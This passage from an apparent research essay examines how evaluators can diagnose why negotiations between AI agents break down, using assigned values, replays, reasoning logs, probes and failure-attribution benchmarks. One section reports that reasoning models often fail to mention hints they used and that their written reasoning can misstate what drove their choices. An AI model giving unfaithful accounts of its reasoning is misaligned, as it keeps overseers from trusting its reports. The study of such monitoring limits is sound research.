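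Some of the outcomes that Bayes correlated equilibrium allows may not last. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (2022) points out that players may regret their choices once they see what the others did. It proposes a stricter condition, under which nobody would want to change their action after seeing everyone else's. This condition makes sense for firms that can revise their decisions, but not for a single demand that the proposer can't withdraw, because a proposer whose demand has just led to a fight will usually regret it, even if the demand was a sensible gamble.

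### Attributing conflict between AI systems

Researchers who study cooperation between AI systems have worked more on listing the causes of conflict than on identifying from a record which cause was at work. Clifton's list is meant to cover all the causes of conflict between agents that maximise their expected payoffs, apart from a few implausible cases. It separates private information and commitment problems, which can cause conflict even when each agent correctly predicts how the others will play, from miscoordination, which requires a wrong prediction.

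A complete list of causes helps an evaluator avoid overlooking one, but some causes would look the same in a log. In miscoordination through incompatible commitments, each agent binds itself to punish any settlement outside the range it has chosen, and the two ranges don't overlap. Unforgivingness, as Clifton calls it, is a preference for punishing the other side indefinitely over accepting a less favourable settlement. Two unforgiving agents behave as though they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to make one. Clifton adds that inferring preferences from behaviour is especially hard when several agents interact, because each agent's choices also reflect what it thinks the others will do.

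An experiment by Hammond and colleagues shows how the categories overlap. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. In 40 simulations, the two copies failed to clear a path 31 times, compared with twice for copies without the special training. The comparison shows that the training caused most of the failures. Hostility can't explain them, since both agents wanted to let the vehicle through. Hammond and colleagues classify the case under both miscoordination and information asymmetry. Both labels are reasonable, because the drivers had incompatible expectations and neither knew which rules the other had learned.

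One conflict can have several causes at different stages. An information asymmetry might start it, unstable dynamics might make it worse, and a lack of trust might keep the two sides from ending it. A log of only the final outcome would not separate these stages.

The agents' capability may also help an evaluator tell the causes apart. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination between agents with the same goal to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others. They don't expect the same of bargaining failures from private information, because these come from the parties' incentives. If they are right, breakdowns that persist among the most capable models would more likely come from private information. This inference calls for caution, because two of the newest models in the auctions that Erdogan and colleagues ran lost the most from incompatible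 guesses. Those agents wanted different things from each trade and couldn't talk before choosing their prices, so the expectation may still be right for agents that share a goal and can communicate.

Another possible test is to give agents a credible way to disclose their private information. In the $100 example, a low-cost responder would prove its cost if it could, because doing so would get it an offer of $46. The proposer could then assume that any responder offering no proof had the high cost, and there would be no fights. Hostile responders, however, would keep fighting. Unlike the experiment in which researchers told agents each other's values, this test lets the agents choose whether to disclose.

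Some agents have a good reason to keep part of their information secret, as Japan did with its war plan in 1904. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, by DiGiovanni and Clifton, studies AI agents that can reveal private information on condition that the other side commits to a particular agreement. Clifton reports that such agents always have an efficient equilibrium available. They may not reach it, so a fight between them could still come from miscoordination. Clifton also warns that a small improvement in agents' ability to disclose information could make conflict worse, even if perfect disclosure would prevent it. An increase in fights after a partial improvement therefore wouldn't show that private information was irrelevant.

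Disclosure may achieve less if the two sides interpret information differently. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that humans and AI systems would be especially prone to conflict through failures of information, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and people can't easily interpret how the systems work. Better measurement and interpretability could help with both problems. But Goldstein also expects humans and AI systems to analyse the same information differently, which resembles Kirshner's objection to the rationalist account.

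No method is yet established for diagnosing failures between agents. According to Hammond and colleagues, researchers are still working out the causal pathways that evaluations of multiple agents would have to rest on. They raise a similar difficulty about legal liability, where it may be unclear how to divide the blame for a harm that several agents caused together, even if it is clear who is responsible for each agent. They suggest that joint and several liability could help, a rule that lets the injured party recover the full loss from any one of those responsible. A court could then award compensation without first settling how much each agent contributed, although the parties might still argue about that among themselves.

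## What assigned values, repeated runs and reasoning logs add

An evaluator who designs the test can know much more than an outsider who has only a log of outcomes. The evaluator can write each agent's costs into its prompt, run the same encounter many times, and often read the reasoning an agent writes before it acts.

### Checking breakdowns against assigned values

Suppose an evaluator assigns responders costs spread evenly between $0 and $50, as in the corrected model. Ten language models each play the responder in 100 encounters, and a script demands $65 every time. If the responders act on their costs, the fights will all involve costs below $15. If they ignore their costs, the fights will fall across the whole range:

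| What the responders do | Fights with a cost below $15 | Fights with a cost of $15 or more | Fights per language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on their costs | 300 | 0 | 30 |
| Three models always fight, seven never do | 90 | 210 | 100 for three, 0 for seven |
| Every model refuses at random 30% of the time | About 90 | About 210 | About 30 |

The breakdown rate is 30% in every row, but the evaluator can now tell the rows apart. The $15 line applies only to a demand of $65. If the agents choose their own demands, the evaluator has to compare each offer with that responder's reservation value.

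Real results will probably be a mixture. Suppose one of the ten models always fights and the other nine act on their costs. There will be 370 fights. In 70 of them, the responder had a cost of at least $15, so hidden costs can't explain why it refused. Another 270 came from low-cost responders that would have accepted a better offer. In the last 30, the model that always fights also had a low cost, so either cause would have been enough.

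The evaluator also needs to check the proposer. If a proposer demands $90, every responder with a cost below $40 should refuse, and 80% of encounters will end in a fight. The assigned costs predict all of these fights. But the proposer averages only $42 when it could have had $50 for certain, so its demand was a poor gamble. It may have misjudged the responders, or it may prefer to fight.

These comparisons assume that agents act on the values in their prompts. Most current models respect a simple price limit. TERMS-Bench shows researchers both sides' hidden values, so Zhang and colleagues could count serious violations, such as an agent breaking its own limit. Seven of the 13 models committed none, and the worst committed them in about 2% of encounters.

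More complicated preferences seem to have less influence. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had agents negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery date and warranty. They gave each agent private weights for the terms, but the final agreements depended much more on the first price proposed than on these weights. If refusals work the same way, breakdowns may not correspond to the assigned values, and an evaluator could wrongly conclude that private information played no part.

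An evaluator can check for this by measuring the lowest offer each responder will accept. A responder with a cost of $20 should accept anything above $30. Suppose it refuses everything below $45. The evaluator then lowers the responder's cost to $10. If its lowest acceptable offer rises to $55, the responder is using its cost but adding $15 for something else, perhaps a taste for fighting. If its lowest acceptable offer stays at $45, the responder is ignoring its cost.

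Once agents are in use, their values belong to the people and companies they represent, and perhaps nobody has recorded them. In the failed purchase of cooking oil, the café could show an evaluator that its agent's limit was $50, confirming that the agent told the truth when it said it couldn't go higher. But without the supplier's limit, the evaluator wouldn't know whether a deal had been possible.

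### Replaying the same encounter

Running an encounter again with the same private values shows how much of the result was chance. Let *r* be the probability that a particular encounter breaks down, and let *R* be the average of *r* over all encounters. If a breakdown counts as 1 and a deal as 0, the total variance of the results is *R*(1 − *R*), which splits into two parts:

*R*(1 − *R*) = average of (*r* − *R*)² + average of *r*(1 − *r*)

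The average of (*r* − *R*)² is the variance between encounters, which is large when some encounters break down much more often than others. The average of *r*(1 − *r*) is the variance within replays, which is large when replays of the same encounter often end differently.

Suppose an evaluator replays 100 encounters 20 times each, and about 600 of the 2,000 runs break down. If private information is the cause and the agents are deterministic, meaning that they always act the same way in the same situation, 30 encounters fail every time and 70 never do. If random error is the cause, each encounter fails in about 30% of its replays. The overall rate is the same, but the variance is in a different place:

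| How often encounters break down | Variance between encounters | Variance within replays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 always, 70 never | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| All 100 in 30% of replays | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 20 always, 80 in 12.5% of replays | 0.1225 | 0.0875 | 0.21 |

In the last row, 58% of the variance is between encounters, but the 20 encounters that always fail account for two thirds of the breakdowns. The share of variance that a cause explains is therefore not the same as the share of breakdowns it explains.

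With only 20 replays of each encounter, the number of breakdowns will vary around six by chance. About 78 of the 100 encounters would have between four and eight. The observed rates would then have a variance of about 0.01, although the true variance is zero. To correct for this, the evaluator can multiply each encounter's observed breakdown rate by its observed deal rate, average the products, divide by 19 (one less than the number of replays) and subtract the result from the observed variance.

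Running each encounter just twice can help show whether agents fail at random. Deterministic agents would get the same result both times in all 100 encounters, while agents that fail at random 30% of the time would do so in about 58.

Replays alone can't distinguish private information from stable hostility, because a responder that always fights also fails in every replay. The evaluator can distinguish them by pairing each of ten language models with each of ten costs, from $2.50 to $47.50 in steps of $5, and having the script demand $65. Either cause would make 30 of the 100 pairings fail in every replay, but hidden costs would make all ten models fail at the three lowest costs, while hostility would make three models fail at every cost.

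Outcomes can also vary between replays without any error. In one equilibrium of the experiment with six possible sums, players with $1 to share fail to agree 71% of the time. Private information causes these failures, but whether a particular replay fails is still random.

The evaluator also has to decide how much randomness to allow. Zhang and colleagues ran each TERMS-Bench encounter once, at a temperature of zero, which makes a language model choose its most likely next word. Replays at that setting should mostly give the same outcome, even if it depended on an irrelevant detail of the prompt. For example, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) found that models consistently favoured certain letters when the possible actions were labelled A and B. A model that favours A will fight in every replay if A means "fight", but swapping the labels would expose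 the problem.

Replays must also start without any memory of earlier ones, or the agents could learn each other's private values from them.

### How far to trust written reasoning

If a model's written reasoning were a reliable account of how it made its choice, an evaluator could tell from it whether a responder refused because it had little to lose by fighting or in order to hurt the proposer.

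Researchers have tested this by putting a hint in a question and checking whether a model that relies on the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, acknowledge using the hint less than 20% of the time. It also cites evidence that reasoning models are more faithful than other models.

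A model's written reasoning may be more reliable when the answer depends on it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes evidence for this, but also evidence that models can keep writing long after the answer is settled. Deciding whether $35 is better than a fight worth $30 is so simple that a model could easily do it without using what it writes. Its choices in a negotiation over ten contract terms might depend more on the written reasoning.

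An agent's statements about its opponent can also be misleading. Sobotka and colleagues compared three open-weight models' statements about hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, with the predictions of probes. A probe is a simple statistical model trained to predict the hidden fact from the network's internal activity. In four of five tests, the probes were more accurate than the models' statements. An agent that misstates its opponent's position may therefore contain better information than its log shows.

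But a probe doesn't show that the model used this information. Sobotka and colleagues found that the models would have earned higher payoffs in about 95% of games if they had chosen the best action given the probes' estimates. Probing also requires access to the network's internal activity, which companies generally don't provide for closed models.

Cosentino and colleagues found a similar gap between written reasoning and action. They gave some agents a ranked summary of the other side's priorities, and these agents identified the priorities accurately and early in their reasoning. But when only the seller had this information, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither side had it.

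A false belief recorded in a log may not have caused the breakdown, either. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model facing an opponent that played at random identified the opponent correctly 26% of the time, but had an 87% chance of choosing the best action. Constant defection was the best response to that opponent and also a safe choice for a model that was unsure. Similarly, a proposer in the $100 example might write that only 10% of responders have the low cost when the true figure is 30%. It would demand $69 with either belief, so correcting the error would not prevent the fight.

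Testing the stated reason is more reliable. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factor that a model called decisive and checking whether its behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. For example, suppose a responder refuses $35 and writes that its reason was that fighting would cost it only $5. The evaluator can replay the encounter with a cost of $20, which makes fighting worth only $30. If the responder still refuses $35, its low cost wasn't the deciding factor.

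### Finding the step that went wrong

Reading logs by hand takes a long time, so researchers have tried to automate failure attribution, which means identifying the agent responsible for a failure and the step where that agent went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 systems. In each system, a team of agents worked on a shared task, such as answering a question that required searching the web. Three experts each spent 23 to 31 hours labelling the failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

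Zhang, Yin and colleagues counted an error as decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps accordingly, would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors met this test, they chose the earliest. Using language models, they correctly identified the agent responsible in at best 53.5% of cases and the exact step in at best 14.2%.

A fuller record makes it easier to attribute failures. Who&When includes what the agents wrote but not the full inputs they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that this omission makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the Who&When cases. They collected 220 new failures with the agents' inputs and details of how each system worked. They also tried rerunning the system from a suspect step to see whether a change there would have prevented the failure.

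Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, instead traced how information passed from one step to another. They tested their method on Who&When and on 300 cases from a newer dataset, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the creators of Who&When Pro inserted an error into a successful run and kept the case only if the run then failed, so they knew where each failure began. The best results from these studies are:

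| Test | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, Zhang, Yin and colleagues | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| New failures, agents' outputs only, Chen, Wang and colleagues | 54% | 17% |
| The same failures, full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The same failures, full record and re-running | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When, Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |

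Newer models account for some of the improvement on Who&When. When Deng and colleagues ran the 2025 methods on these models, the methods found the right step in up to 37.5% of cases. The higher scores on Who&When Pro may partly reflect its clearer labels, or inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, on Who&When, every method it compared found it harder to identify the exact step of a failure than the agent responsible. It also notes that longer logs usually make attribution more ambiguous.

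Diagnosis is hard partly because a failure may have no single correct explanation. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently labeled 289 logs disagreed about which steps caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. For instance, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept writing code first. The paper argues that language models seemed bad at attributing failures largely because earlier tests accepted only one answer.

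Bargaining makes this problem worse because the agents don't share a goal. When a low-cost responder refuses a demand for $69, the fight could have been avoided if the proposer had demanded $54 or if the responder had accepted. Neither agent made an error, since the demand was a sensible gamble and the responder was right to refuse it. But under the rule of choosing the earliest decisive error, the proposer would get the blame.

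An evaluator of a failed negotiation also needs to know what kind of failure it was, and the automated methods are much weaker at identifying this. Deng and colleagues' method identified the type of error in at most 41% of the Who&When Pro cases. The dataset has 18 error types, in areas such as perception, planning and coordination. A tool that has to choose one of them will report a mistake even in a breakdown where neither agent made one.

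### Whether the agents would have settled

By Gartzke's reasoning, the responder's assigned cost "can predict but not explain" a fight, because the proposer didn't know that cost when it chose its demand. He compared explaining a single war to explaining why a coin came up heads.

To diagnose the conflict, though, an evaluator only needs to establish whether the two sides would have settled if they had shared the information, not explain the demand. Unlike a historian, an evaluator can test this by replaying the encounter and telling the proposer the responder's cost. Zhang, Yin and colleagues use similar reasoning when they define an error as decisive if changing that one step would have changed the result.

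The 30 encounters that always failed in the earlier example will then all settle if hidden costs were the cause, but none will settle if the responders always fight.

The evaluator should also replay the failures without disclosing anything. Suppose random error caused 30 breakdowns in a single run of 100 encounters. About 21 of them would settle if the evaluator ran them again, whether or not the proposer knew the costs. An evaluator who replayed them only with disclosure might conclude that disclosure prevents 70% of breakdowns.

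The TERMS-Bench replays that disclosed the counterpart's type measured how much the agents gained on average, not which failed deals would have succeeded.

If agents settle after their private information is disclosed, the result is stronger evidence about what caused the original breakdown than if they fail to agree again. Disclosure can create new problems, as it did in the auctions where more trades failed when agents knew each other's values. A second breakdown may therefore come from incompatible expectations even if private information caused the first.

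The diagnosis affects what a developer should do. If the agents settle once they share their costs, a credible way to disclose those costs could prevent similar fights. Training the responder to be more agreeable might also prevent fights, but only by making it accept offers that are worse for its principal than fighting.
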